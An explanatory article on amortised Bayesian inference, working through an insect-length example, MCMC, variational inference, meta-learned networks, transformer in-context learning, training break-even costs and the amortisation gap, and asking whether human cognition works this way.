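# Amortised inference: moving computation from run time to training time, and whether people do it

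## What Bayesian inference costs and what it means to amortise it

Amortised inference answers questions about uncertain things quickly by doing most of the computation before anyone asks. The term comes from bookkeeping, where a firm amortises a machine by spreading its price over the years of use. Amortised inference similarly spreads the earlier computation over the many related questions it helps to answer. Statisticians use the method to fit models that standard techniques handle slowly. Psychologists became interested because it might explain why people seem to draw hard inferences and make complicated plans in seconds, although the textbook methods for doing either are slow.

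### Three insects

In *Meta-learned models of cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) use the example of a biologist who has discovered a new insect species. The biologist has measured three specimens, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next. The biologist also knows that mean lengths across all species follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals within a species vary around its mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Binz and colleagues call these assumptions "somewhat unrealistic".

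The unknown quantity is the species mean, μ. What the biologist believes about μ before measuring anything is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the measured lengths x for a given value of μ: if μ were 14, the three readings would be unremarkable, and if μ were 6 they would be close to impossible. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result:

p(μ | x) = p(x | μ) p(μ) / p(x)

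The left-hand side is the posterior, the biologist's beliefs about μ after seeing the data. The denominator, p(x), is the normalising constant, also called the evidence. It is the numerator summed over every possible value of μ, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

When the prior and likelihood are both normal, the posterior is normal too, and its mean is an average that weights each source of information by one over its variance. The prior has weight 1/9 and each insect has weight 1/4, so the total weight is 1/9 + 3/4, or about 0.861. The three lengths sum to 43, which gives a posterior mean of (10/9 + 43/4) / 0.861, or about 13.77 cm. The plain average of the three insects is 14.33 cm, so the prior has pulled the estimate slightly towards 10. The posterior variance is 1/0.861, or about 1.16, so the standard deviation is about 1.08 cm.

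The biologist asked about the next insect, and the posterior predictive distribution gives the answer. It averages the predictions for every value of μ, weighting each by its posterior probability. Its variance is 5.16, the sum of 1.16 for uncertainty about the species mean and 4 for how much individuals vary around that mean, so its standard deviation is about 2.27 cm. The biologist can expect an insect of 13.77 cm and be 95% sure that it will measure between roughly 9.3 and 18.2 cm.

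| Lengths seen so far (cm) | Estimate of species mean | Standard deviation of that estimate | Standard deviation for the next insect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.00 | 3.00 | 3.61 |
| 16 | 14.15 | 1.66 | 2.60 |
| 16, 12 | 13.27 | 1.28 | 2.37 |
| 16, 12, 15 | 13.77 | 1.08 | 2.27 |

More specimens would bring the third column closer to zero, but the last column would never fall below 2, because individuals differ no matter how well we know the species.

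### Where the exact method breaks down

A pocket calculator can do all of this because the total over every value of μ has a formula. Most models have no such formula. Suppose the biologist sets a trap that catches two new species which look alike. Each insect could belong to either species, so p(x) becomes a sum over every way of sorting the catch. There are 8 ways to sort three insects and 2ⁿ ways to sort n. A computer that adds a billion terms a second needs about eighteen minutes for forty insects and about 36 years for sixty.

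Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, work through a model of this kind, a mixture of K groups, where the sum has Kⁿ terms. Each term is easy to compute, but there are too many of them. For two species, a biologist could avoid the sum by trying a grid of possible values for the two means, since the insects can be scored one at a time for any fixed pair of means. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of species. At a hundred values per mean, two species need 10,000 grid points and ten species need 10²⁰.

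Medical diagnosis offers a case that somebody actually wanted to solve. The QMR-DT network links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 symptoms and test results. If each disease is either present or absent, a patient can be in any of 2⁶⁰⁰ states, a number with 181 digits. Clever use of a model's structure can shrink such sums, and a tailor-made exact algorithm for this network, Quickscore, dates from 1989. Even so, *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011) describes exact inference in models of this size as apparently infeasible, and many researchers turned to approximations. (The figure 2ⁿ is the bill for the obvious method. Whether every method must pay something like it is a harder, formal question.)

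### Two ways to approximate at run time

Run time is when a question arrives and needs an answer. Machine-learning papers often call it inference time or test time. Two approximations are computed at run time, and neither requires computing p(x).

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, approximates the posterior with a large sample from it. The algorithm starts at some value of the unknown, proposes a nearby one, and decides whether to move by comparing how probable the two are. In the insect example, suppose the chain is at μ = 13 and the proposal is 14. Prior times likelihood is 1.27 times as large at 14, so the chain moves. From 14, it would accept a proposal to go back to 13 with probability 1/1.27, or 0.79. The unknown p(x) divides both sides of the comparison and cancels. Over a long run the chain visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability, so the sample becomes exact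 in the limit. The run can need to be very long, because each step starts from the last one and neighbouring samples carry much the same information. Each chain also samples from only one posterior. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a paper on fitting models of human decision times, describes MCMC as a method that "always performs inference from scratch for each new dataset".

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The analyst picks a family of manageable distributions, such as all the normal ones, and a computer adjusts the settings until one member, q, lies as close as possible to the posterior. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. Measuring it directly would again require p(x), but there is a way round:

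log p(x) = KL(q, posterior) + ELBO(q)

The last term, the evidence lower bound, contains only quantities the computer can calculate or estimate. Since log p(x) does not depend on q, raising the bound lowers the divergence. For the three insects this would recover the exact answer, because the true posterior is itself normal. Usually the family does not contain the posterior, and running the optimisation for longer cannot close the gap. Blei and colleagues note that variational inference tends to be faster than MCMC but generally understates the posterior's variance. They would use MCMC on a small data set that took twenty years to collect, and variational inference on a billion text documents. A new species, or one more insect of the old one, changes the target, and the standard version of variational inference then has to repeat the whole optimisation.

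### Storing answers and learning a mapping

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call algorithms like these memoryless, because answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. This doesn't matter to someone with a single question, but questions tend to come in related groups. They point out that a person looking at a picture keeps moving their head and eyes, and so faces a continual series of slightly different versions of the same problem.

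Amortised inference exploits similarities between related inference problems. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) is an early paper describing how computation done upfront can make inference rapid for a wide range of queries. There are two quite different ways to do this.

One way to amortise inference is to store particular answers and look them up, which computer scientists call memoisation. Gershman and Goodman illustrate it with a blotchy photograph of a dalmatian. Most people struggle to see the dog at first but see it instantly from then on, presumably because they are no longer working it out. A stored answer can also be used in a larger calculation. A biologist who has written down "mean 13.77, standard deviation 1.08" can find the chance that the next insect will exceed 16 cm (about 16%), or update the estimate with a fourth measurement, without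 going back to the specimens. But the note doesn't help with a different species. Memory is also limited, so somebody or something has to choose which answers to keep.

The other way is to learn a general mapping from questions to answers. For the insects, algebra supplies one ready-made. If t specimens have lengths that sum to S, the posterior mean is

(40 + 9S) / (4 + 9t)

The biologist now has lengths of 9, 11 and 8 cm from a species they have never seen. The formula gives 292/31, or 9.42 cm, with a little arithmetic. This requires no stored answer for the species, and no chain or optimisation. Most models have no such formula, but a neural network can learn to approximate one from many worked or simulated examples. The trained network, called a recognition model, takes in data and returns an approximate answer in a single pass.

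Gershman and Goodman count flexible lookup as amortised inference, whereas *Memory as a Computational Resource* (Dasgupta and Gershman, 2021) reserves "amortization" for the neural-network kind and describes it as a distributed form of memoisation. The broad sense is more convenient when talking about people, since nobody knows at the outset which of the two they do. The difference still matters, most clearly when a question is new. A lookup table then has no entry, while a learned mapping always returns an answer, which may be excellent or badly wrong.

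The network learns the mapping at training time, when it adjusts its weights on many examples. At run time the weights normally stay fixed. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library built on this division. The user supplies a simulator, a program that draws parameters from the prior and generates data from them. Networks train on the simulated pairs and can then return a posterior for any compatible data set almost at once. To check whether a method's 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, a statistician has to fit the model to many simulated data sets, usually hundreds, which can take too much computation with MCMC but takes very little with a trained network. The approach began as a way to handle models whose likelihood nobody can compute. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with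 Machine Learning* (2026), researchers now also choose it for its speed where conventional methods would work.

### The claim about people

Many psychologists explain human judgement as an approximation to Bayesian inference, with considerable success in perception, movement and everyday prediction. People are also thought capable of model-based planning, choosing actions by working out their consequences with a model of the world. Doing either directly takes a lot of computation, so if people do something like them in a second or two, they must use a shortcut.

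Binz and colleagues propose that the shortcut is training. Their article is about meta-learning, in which a system trains on a whole family of learning problems to become good at learning each one. They write that traditional models of planning and causal reasoning are often slow at run time, whereas meta-learned systems have moved most of the work to training time, which "may therefore explain how people can perform such intricate computations". They quote the point about moving the work from *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks to answer cause-and-effect questions about small systems of variables that the networks had not encountered before. Dasgupta and colleagues compared their artificial agents with formal methods of causal inference and did not test people. The suggestion that the same explanation applies to people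 is Binz and colleagues' own, and they make it tentatively, in half a sentence.

People answer quickly, as systems trained in advance do, but that is fairly weak evidence on its own that people trained in advance, because other methods are fast too. Someone who ran MCMC in their head and stopped after a handful of samples would answer quickly and a bit erratically, and someone using a rule of thumb would answer more quickly still. Binz and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the article that human learning shows signs of both sampling and variational approximation, and that which method describes people best is an empirical question. Speed can't settle that question, so evidence would have to come from what people's answers depend on, including the mistakes in them.

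It also makes a difference how much the claim is supposed to cover, because it comes in three strengths.

The most modest version of the claim is that people reuse computation by keeping all or part of a result and drawing on it when a related question comes up. If so, answering a simple question first should speed up the answer to a later question that contains it, and errors in the first answer should carry over to the second. A mind that did this with only a good lookup table would satisfy the claim.

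A stronger version is that people learn mappings that let them quickly answer questions they have never worked through. Showing that people remember earlier results does not establish this. Systematic errors would be better evidence, because people who rely on a mapping learned from experience should do well on the kinds of question they have met often and poorly on rare ones, even when the rare ones are no harder to compute.

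The strongest version of the claim is that meta-learning of the kind used in AI describes how people acquired those mappings. Supporting it requires an account of what the practice problems were, what served as the error signal, and whether the training happened within one lifetime or over the course of evolution. Here Binz and colleagues are more cautious than their remark about speed suggests. They distinguish between studying how people get better at learning and using meta-learning as a tool for building models to compare with people, and they advocate the second. For that purpose, only the finished network matters. They call the timescale of human meta-learning, and how much of it is due to evolution or development, important questions that are not their focus. That is a reasonable way to limit an article, but it fits poorly with the explanation of speed, because moving computation to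 training time can explain why people are quick only if they or their ancestors went through something that served as training.

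## How a network is trained to infer in a single pass

Algebra gave the biologist the formula (40 + 9S) / (4 + 9t) for a species' mean length. A neural network can come close to the same rule without any algebra, by practising on species that a computer invents. Binz and colleagues fit the whole procedure into about thirty lines of code. One round of it goes like this:

1. The program draws a problem from the family. Here it draws a species mean μ from the biologist's prior. Suppose the draw is 12.6 cm.
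2. It draws observations from that problem, in this case a few individual lengths that scatter around 12.6 cm.
3. The network reads the lengths in turn and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next one.
4. The program draws the next length and scores the prediction by the logarithm of the probability (strictly, the probability density) it gave to that length.
5. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the score, discards the species and goes back to step 1.

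Suppose the lengths so far are 16, 12 and 15 cm and the next insect measures 13 cm. The exact Bayesian prediction, 13.77 cm with a standard deviation of 2.27, scores −1.80 in natural logarithms. A network that ignores its input and always predicts 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3.61 scores −2.55. A network that predicts 14.33 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −3.78, even though 14.33 cm is closer than 10 cm to the true length, because its narrow prediction leaves very little probability for a miss of 1.3 cm.

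The program gives the network only lengths, never the value of μ. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that training over many tasks is enough for such a system to pick up their regularities without labels that identify the task.

Learning happens in two loops. The slow outer loop changes the network's weights from one species to the next. In the fast inner loop, the network reads the lengths within one species without changing its weights. Binz and colleagues use a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each item to the next. For the insects, the state needs to encode only the number of specimens so far and the sum of their lengths, which are t and S in the formula. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because the rest of the data adds nothing to the prediction.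 After training, the weights stay fixed and a new specimen changes only the state.

### Why this practice leads to Bayes' rule

Training looks for the predictor q that maximises the average score

E[ log q(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) ]

where the average runs over species drawn from the prior and lengths drawn from the likelihood. In practice the program averages over N simulated species and searches only among the predictors that the network can produce with some setting of its weights.

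The statistician John Aitchison proved in 1975 that, of all possible predictors, the posterior predictive distribution maximises this average. Binz and colleagues base their case for meta-learning on this theorem, and remark that popular textbooks on probabilistic machine learning omit it.

If we simulate a very large number of species and keep only those whose first three lengths are very close to 16, 12 and 15 cm, the means of the remaining species follow the posterior distribution, and their fourth lengths follow the posterior predictive distribution. Discarding the other species has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule, which is why Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, call the training samples "Bayes-filtered". The network has to give a single answer to 16, 12 and 15, so its average score over the remaining species depends on how well that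 answer fits all of their fourth lengths.

The proof compares the posterior predictive distribution p with any rival r. Fix the data d that both have received. The next observation x then occurs with probability p(x | d), so the rival's average shortfall is

Σ p(x | d) log [ p(x | d) / r(x | d) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. It cannot be negative, because log z is never more than z − 1. Setting z = r/p gives

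Σ p log(r/p) ≤ Σ p (r/p − 1) = Σ r − Σ p ≤ 0

The last step holds because p adds up to one and r cannot add up to more. The left-hand side is the shortfall with its sign reversed, so the shortfall is zero or more, and it is zero only when r and p agree. This is true for every possible d. The rival's overall shortfall is an average of such quantities and cannot be negative either. (For continuous lengths, integrals replace the sums.)

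For the insects it is easy to work out how much some simpler rules lose after three specimens.

| Prediction for the fourth insect | Average shortfall (natural-log units) |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior predictive | 0 |
| Plain average of the three, standard deviation 2.31 cm | 0.016 |
| Plain average of the three, standard deviation 2 cm | 0.039 |
| Always 10 cm, standard deviation 3.61 cm | 0.462 |

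A rule that ignores the prior completely but allows for the right amount of uncertainty loses only 0.016. So a network can score nearly as well as Bayes' rule without using the prior, which most people would consider an essential part of the rule.

The theorem also concerns the average over the whole family, so another rule can score better on particular members. If a species has a mean of 19 cm, three standard deviations above the centre, the exact rule underestimates it by about 1.2 cm on average after three specimens. The plain average scores better on that species because it doesn't have this bias. The exact rule still scores better over the whole family because it does better on species near 10 cm, which are far more common.

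Ortega and colleagues worked out the argument for sequences of symbols in general. They describe the method as turning a hard inference problem into regression, which means fitting a curve to examples. They also use it to explain where a learner's preferences come from. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 can continue with 5 or with 29, since a fourth-degree polynomial passes through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 29, but almost everybody says 5. A network will also predict 5 if its training contained many more simple sequences than ones like the second, because the frequency of each kind in training serves as the network's prior.

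They also give an upper bound on the loss from starting without the right hypothesis. If the prior gives the true hypothesis a probability of 1/8, the exact Bayesian predictor loses at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits in total compared with one that used the true hypothesis from the start, however long the sequence. All of this assumes that the process generating the data belongs to the family used in training.

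Training needs only samples. A normal prior allows negative insect lengths, and Binz and colleagues suggest that an exponential prior would make more sense. With that prior, the posterior has no formula, but the programmer only has to change the line of code that draws μ and retrain the network. With a large enough database of measurements from real species, the network could be trained without anyone writing down a prior or a likelihood.

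### What the theorem does not guarantee

Aitchison's theorem identifies the best predictor among all possible ones, but it does not guarantee that a given network can represent that predictor or that training will find the weights for it.

Binz and colleagues are not very worried about whether a network can represent the right function, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. But real networks have a limited size, and their designer must also choose the form of their output. If the biologist's trap holds two look-alike species of very different lengths, the correct prediction has two peaks, and a network that outputs one mean and one standard deviation cannot express it. Having the network output a mixture of several normal distributions would mostly solve this problem.

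The network's layout can matter as well. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) study simplified transformers. A transformer processes all the items of its input together and passes information between them in each layer. Their networks receive examples of a linear relation y = θ·x plus noise and must infer the unknown coefficients θ. Raj and Reddy hold fixed the total amount of information that the items can exchange, and ask whether spreading the exchange over several layers helps.

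Adding layers does not help when θ has a normal prior. The uncertainty left after a measurement is then the same whatever the result, so a later layer has no reason to adapt its choice of measurement to an earlier result. A second test used a prior shaped like a branching tree, in which each possible θ corresponds to a path from the trunk to a leaf. Here an early layer can find which branch contains the answer, and later layers can measure only within that branch. Networks with several layers did better on this family, in line with the theory. A designer who chose a one-layer network because it worked perfectly under a normal prior would therefore have built in an error that training could not remove.

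Binz and colleagues know of no theorem guaranteeing that training finds the right weights. The alternative is to train networks on problems with known exact answers and compare the networks' outputs with those answers.

### Comparisons with exact Bayesian agents

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues made this comparison on fourteen families of problems, all of which have exact solutions. In ten of them, the network had to predict the next observation, such as a coin toss, the roll of a loaded die or a number from a normal distribution. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying both against playing the better one. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The networks were small and recurrent, with layers 32 units wide for prediction and 256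 for the bandits.

For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues gave the network and the exact Bayesian predictor the same observations and summed the Kullback–Leibler divergences between their predictions over the 20 steps. For the bandits they compared winnings, because different strategies can be equally good. They trained ten networks on each family and found their behaviour "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact agents'. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same solution. In the paper's illustrated examples, the networks also behaved like the exact agent for 30 steps, ten more than they had trained on.

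Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks reach their answers in the same way as an exact agent. An exact agent can play a bandit with win-or-lose payouts by counting the wins and losses on each arm. They trained a separate small network to translate those counts into the recurrent network's state, and another to translate the state back into counts. If each system's states have a consistent counterpart in the other, and the counterparts lead to the same outputs, then each system can simulate the other. The translations worked well in almost all cases.

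This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because untrained networks often did about as well as trained ones on the measure that compares states. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a recurrent network with random weights already retains information about its recent inputs, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. The agreement in behaviour does not have this problem, but it comes from families simple enough to solve exactly, which do not require a network.

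### A failure to learn the structure of a game

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) used a more complicated task, a video game called *Alchemy* in which the player dips stones into potions to make the stones more valuable. A stone is worth from −3 to 15 points, depending on its size, colour and shape, and each potion changes one stone into another. These rules make up a "chemistry", which stays the same for an episode of ten rounds and then changes. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, but they share many regularities. For example, the red potion always undoes the effect of the green one, whatever that effect is. A player who has learned these regularities can work out most of a new chemistry in a single round.

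Wang and colleagues trained VMPO and IMPALA, two strong agents of the time, for about 4.4 million episodes each. They also trained VMPO for a billion episodes on a symbolic version of the game, which gives the agent a list of the stones and potions instead of a picture. For comparison, they wrote an "ideal observer", which tracks every chemistry that is still possible and searches exhaustively for the best moves, and a player that picks stones and potions at random until a stone reaches its top value.

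| Player | Average score over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO, full game | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random player | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, full game | 140.2 |

VMPO's score was about 8% of the way from random play to the ideal observer, and IMPALA scored worse than random play. VMPO did no better on the symbolic version, so neither vision nor hand movements can explain the result. The agent's moves produced enough information to identify the chemistry, but it used as many potions in the last round as in the first. A model that ignores the opposite pairs fitted its choices better than a model that uses them.

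Later experiments narrowed down the cause. When Wang and colleagues gave the symbolic agent a description of the current chemistry, it scored close to the ideal observer, so it could use that information well. They then removed the description and trained the agent to make extra predictions, such as how many stones and potions of each kind were present. It again scored close to the ideal observer, with no special information during the test. So a network of this kind could represent a good strategy, but training on the game's points alone had not produced one.

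The agents in Alchemy were trained by meta-reinforcement learning, the version of this method used for planning. They learned from rewards, which are much less informative than the score for every prediction used in the insect problem. Wang and colleagues also analysed only one agent in depth. Still, that agent did not learn Bayesian inference from a billion practice episodes with a clear common structure, and it would have been hard to tell how far short it fell without an ideal observer for comparison.

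### Related methods, by what goes in and what comes out

Several other methods train a network to do inference in a single pass, and they differ mainly in the network's inputs and outputs.

The oldest of these systems is the Helmholtz machine, which Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 1995. It takes in one item of data, such as an image, and returns probable hidden causes, such as which shapes are present. Its generative network turns causes into data, and its recognition network infers causes from data. In one phase of training, the generative network produces data and the recognition network is trained to recover the causes. In the other phase, the recognition network infers causes for real data, and the generative network is adjusted so that those causes make the data more probable.

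The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, has the same input and output but trains both networks together on one objective. That objective is the evidence lower bound from ordinary variational inference, averaged over the whole dataset, so one set of weights has to produce a good approximation for every item. The autoencoder learns its model of the world along with the inference, so nobody specifies beforehand what the hidden causes stand for.

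In neural posterior estimation, a network takes in a data set and returns a distribution over the parameters of a scientific model. The BayesFlow library is designed for this. In the insect example, the network would output a distribution for μ, and the program would score it by the log-probability it gave to the μ the program had drawn. Aitchison's proof also works with μ in place of the next length, so the exact posterior is the best possible answer.

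A prior-data fitted network takes in a whole data set and a new case, and returns a prediction for that case. Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced these networks in 2021, using transformers trained on data sets sampled from a prior. The insect network is a small example of the same idea.

| Method | Input | Output | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz machine | One item of data | Hidden causes | Recovering invented causes; explaining real data |
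| Variational autoencoder | One item of data | Hidden causes | Evidence lower bound |
| Neural posterior estimation | A data set | A model's parameters | Log-probability of the true parameters |
| Prior-data fitted network | A data set and a new case | Prediction for that case | Log-probability of the true outcome |

When a network cannot represent the exact posterior, the kind of error it makes depends on the training signal. The evidence lower bound heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so the approximation tends to be too narrow. It tends to be too wide when the network is trained on the log-probability of the truth, which heavily penalises giving almost no probability to values that do occur.

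### Transformers and in-context learning

A large language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. This in-context learning looks very much like the inner loop of the insect network. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that it amounts to inferring the hidden source of the text. Fan (2026) puts the argument in terms of amortised inference in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. If a model is trained to predict outcomes across many tasks and scored by log-probability, the posterior predictive distribution is the unique best predictor, and a transformer with unlimited capacity and data will approach it.

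Fan's argument assumes that the examples within a task come in no particular order, so an exact Bayesian predictor would give the same answer if they were shuffled. Real transformers encode the position of each item, and the order of the examples can change their answers. Fan treats this as a departure from the ideal, which is reasonable as mathematics. But it means that the theorem describes what training pushes a network towards, and finding out what a particular network does requires testing it.

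Reuter and colleagues (2025) train transformers to take in a data set and return a full posterior over the unknowns of a statistical model, whereas a prior-data fitted network returns only predictions. In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) tackle an awkward case, in which the unknowns are the weights of another neural network. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, which should let it express uncertainty. But nobody has a sensible prior for a weight, because a single weight has no meaning on its own.

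Rochussen and Fortuin learn the prior from a collection of related data sets. For each data point, small inference networks produce made-up target values for the units in every hidden layer, along with a noise level for each. Given these targets, finding the posterior for one layer's weights is a standard regression problem with an exact solution. The method works through the layers in order. The training objective combines predictive accuracy on held-out points with an evidence lower bound, which is added so that the posterior itself is accurate too.

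The learned priors generated sawtooth and step functions that were almost indistinguishable from the real ones. Using a learned prior nearly always improved predictions across six approximate inference methods, on three artificial problems and one about rainfall around Switzerland. Large differences between the six methods remained, so a good prior did not make up for poor inference.

The remaining test is more relevant to the question of people, because it involved few practice problems. Rochussen and Fortuin first trained on just two data sets, the measurements of male and of female abalone (a shellfish), and tested on infant abalone. They then trained on ten groups of cells. The best results came from fixing part of the prior by hand and learning the rest, with 80% learned for the abalone and 50% for the cells. On the abalone, the models that learned the whole prior overfitted, picking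 up peculiarities of the two practice data sets. Unlimited simulated practice prevents this problem, but a person with only a handful of experiences might have it.

### Good scores and Bayesian behaviour

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) measures how close transformers come to exact inference on sequences of symbols. It compares them with a Bayesian predictor that is given the family of sources and the prior, but not the settings behind the current sequence. In one of the simplest experiments, Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time and another on coins with every possible bias, then tested both transformers on the 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 tosses, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, which matches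 the transformers' difference well within the margin of error.

In a harder family, each of 16 symbols stands for a hidden pair, with one of two values in the first part and one of eight in the second. The two parts change independently. The code linking symbols to pairs is different in every sequence, so the predictor has to work it out each time. The next table shows the loss per symbol after 1,024 symbols, minus the loss of a predictor given all the settings.

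| Predictor | Extra loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.1430 and 0.1335 |
| Exact Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two runs | 0.0402 and 0.0397 |
| Exact Bayesian predictor for the true family | 0.0378 |

The two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the hidden pairs. The eight-layer transformers came close to the exact answer, but they also trained on four times as many sequences, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of additional training.

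Feder and Urbanke caution that matching the exact predictor's loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior. In the insect example, the plain average loses only 0.016 even though it uses no prior. Their stronger tests give networks data from outside the family they were trained on and check whether they err as an exact Bayesian predictor would. In one test, they trained a transformer on 64 symbols with a fixed code for pairs, then scrambled the code without retraining the network. In theory, a Bayesian predictor that still assumes the old code has a lasting extra loss of 2.237 bits per symbol. On the test sequences, the exact predictor's loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.

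In another test, the hidden settings changed partway through a sequence. A Bayesian predictor should incur twice as much extra loss when both parts of the pair change as when only one does. The transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits, compared with a predicted 0.345. This is weaker evidence because, as Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that handles the two parts separately and in the same way would show the doubling.

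These experiments are small, with at most 64 symbols and 26 million weights, and all the sequences are artificial. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayesian prediction to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family, because there is no exact predictor for the network to approximate. Human experience doesn't meet this condition either, because people meet the same few situations repeatedly and the mix changes as they grow up. Aitchison's theorem therefore cannot be applied to them directly.

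## When the learned answers go wrong and when training repays its cost

An amortised method is worth training only for someone with enough questions. Suppose training takes a time T, and each answer then takes t_net from the network, compared with t_samp from a sampling method such as MCMC. The network becomes cheaper overall once the number of questions exceeds

N* = T / (t_samp − t_net)

In an invented example, training a network takes ten hours, after which it answers each question in 0.01 seconds, while sampling takes 60 seconds per question. The network saves 59.99 seconds per question, so it makes up the 36,000 seconds spent on training after about 600 questions. Someone with only 50 questions could finish in 50 minutes by sampling and would have no reason to train a network. For 100,000 questions, sampling would take 69 days, compared with about ten and a quarter hours for the network,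 including training.

Making this network ten times faster would barely move the break-even point, because its running time is already negligible. A sampler that took 6 seconds would raise the break-even point to about 6,000 questions.

### Measured costs

*VROOM-SBI* (Pal and Jagannathan, 2026) compares training time with the time saved at run time for a problem in radio astronomy. Its networks estimate how magnetic fields have rotated the polarisation of radio waves, one image pixel at a time. A network for one of the four simplest physical models takes 4.4 to 6.4 hours to train. It then needs 0.21 seconds per pixel, against 1.5 to 2 minutes for the standard sampler, so it makes up its training time after 165 to 220 pixels. The paper's image of one galaxy cluster has about 35,700 usable pixels. The full set of twenty networks, which also covers more complicated sources, took 392 hours to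 train and makes up that time after 11,700 to 15,500 pixels, less than half of that image. Pal and Jagannathan point out that the comparison sets hours on a graphics processor against hours on ordinary processors, which do not cost the same.

Two other papers give enough figures to calculate a break-even point. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026) covers models of grouped data, such as pupils within schools. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) covers data about connections and includes a simple test case that MCMC can also handle.

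| Problem | Training | Network, per answer | Sampling, per answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio polarisation, one simple model | About 5.5 hours | 0.21 seconds | 1.5–2 minutes | 165–220 pixels |
| Grouped data | About 12 hours | 4 seconds | 35 minutes | About 21 data sets |
| Connections, test case | 39 minutes | 0.002 seconds | 4 seconds | About 590 data sets |

The connections network trained fastest but takes longest to make up its training time, because MCMC was already quick on that problem. *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026), on signals from pairs of stars, plots the break-even point for sampling times from a second to a week. If each chain takes an hour, training breaks even after 32 windows of data in one setting and 64 in another.

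*Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) applies amortised inference to pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. A typical MCMC fit to one pair takes about 45 hours on 80 processor cores. Training the network took about 300,000 simulations, roughly as many as one MCMC fit, so by the second pair the network has required fewer simulations in total than MCMC would.

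The formula counts a second of computation the same whether it occurs during training or at run time. That is reasonable for an astronomer who wants to keep the electricity bill down, but an animal that has to act within a second cannot use an answer that takes 60 seconds to compute. The animal could benefit from training long before the break-even point, so a brain might amortise even where doing so increases the total computation.

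The formula also assumes that both methods give equally good answers. Pal and Jagannathan compared their two methods on 100 pixels of the real image. The network's typical standard deviation was 3.8 units, against 0.67 for the sampler, and its estimates were systematically two or three units lower. They say the network's distributions are wider because it averages over the range of noise levels in its training data, whereas the sampler uses the noise level of the specific observation.

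### Where the error comes from

A network's answer can differ from the exact posterior for several reasons. The form of the answer may be too restricted, for example if the network can only give a single bell curve but the trap holds two species. The network uses the same mapping for every question, so fitting some questions may make it less accurate on others. Training may end before it has found good weights. The question may also be unlike any in the training data.

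Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, introduced the term "amortization gap" for the cost of sharing a mapping. For data x, let q be the network's answer and let q* be the best answer of the same form, which a computer can find by optimising for x alone. With the evidence lower bound (ELBO) from variational inference, the total error splits into two parts:

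log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)]

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which comes from the restricted form. The second is the amortisation gap. Written as a difference between Kullback–Leibler divergences, it is

KL(q, posterior) − KL(q*, posterior)

Cremer and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on three collections of small images, then optimised the answer separately for each of 1,000 images (100 for the photographs). Each answer was a set of independent bell curves, one for each hidden cause.

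| Images | Approximation gap (natural-log units) | Amortisation gap (natural-log units) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

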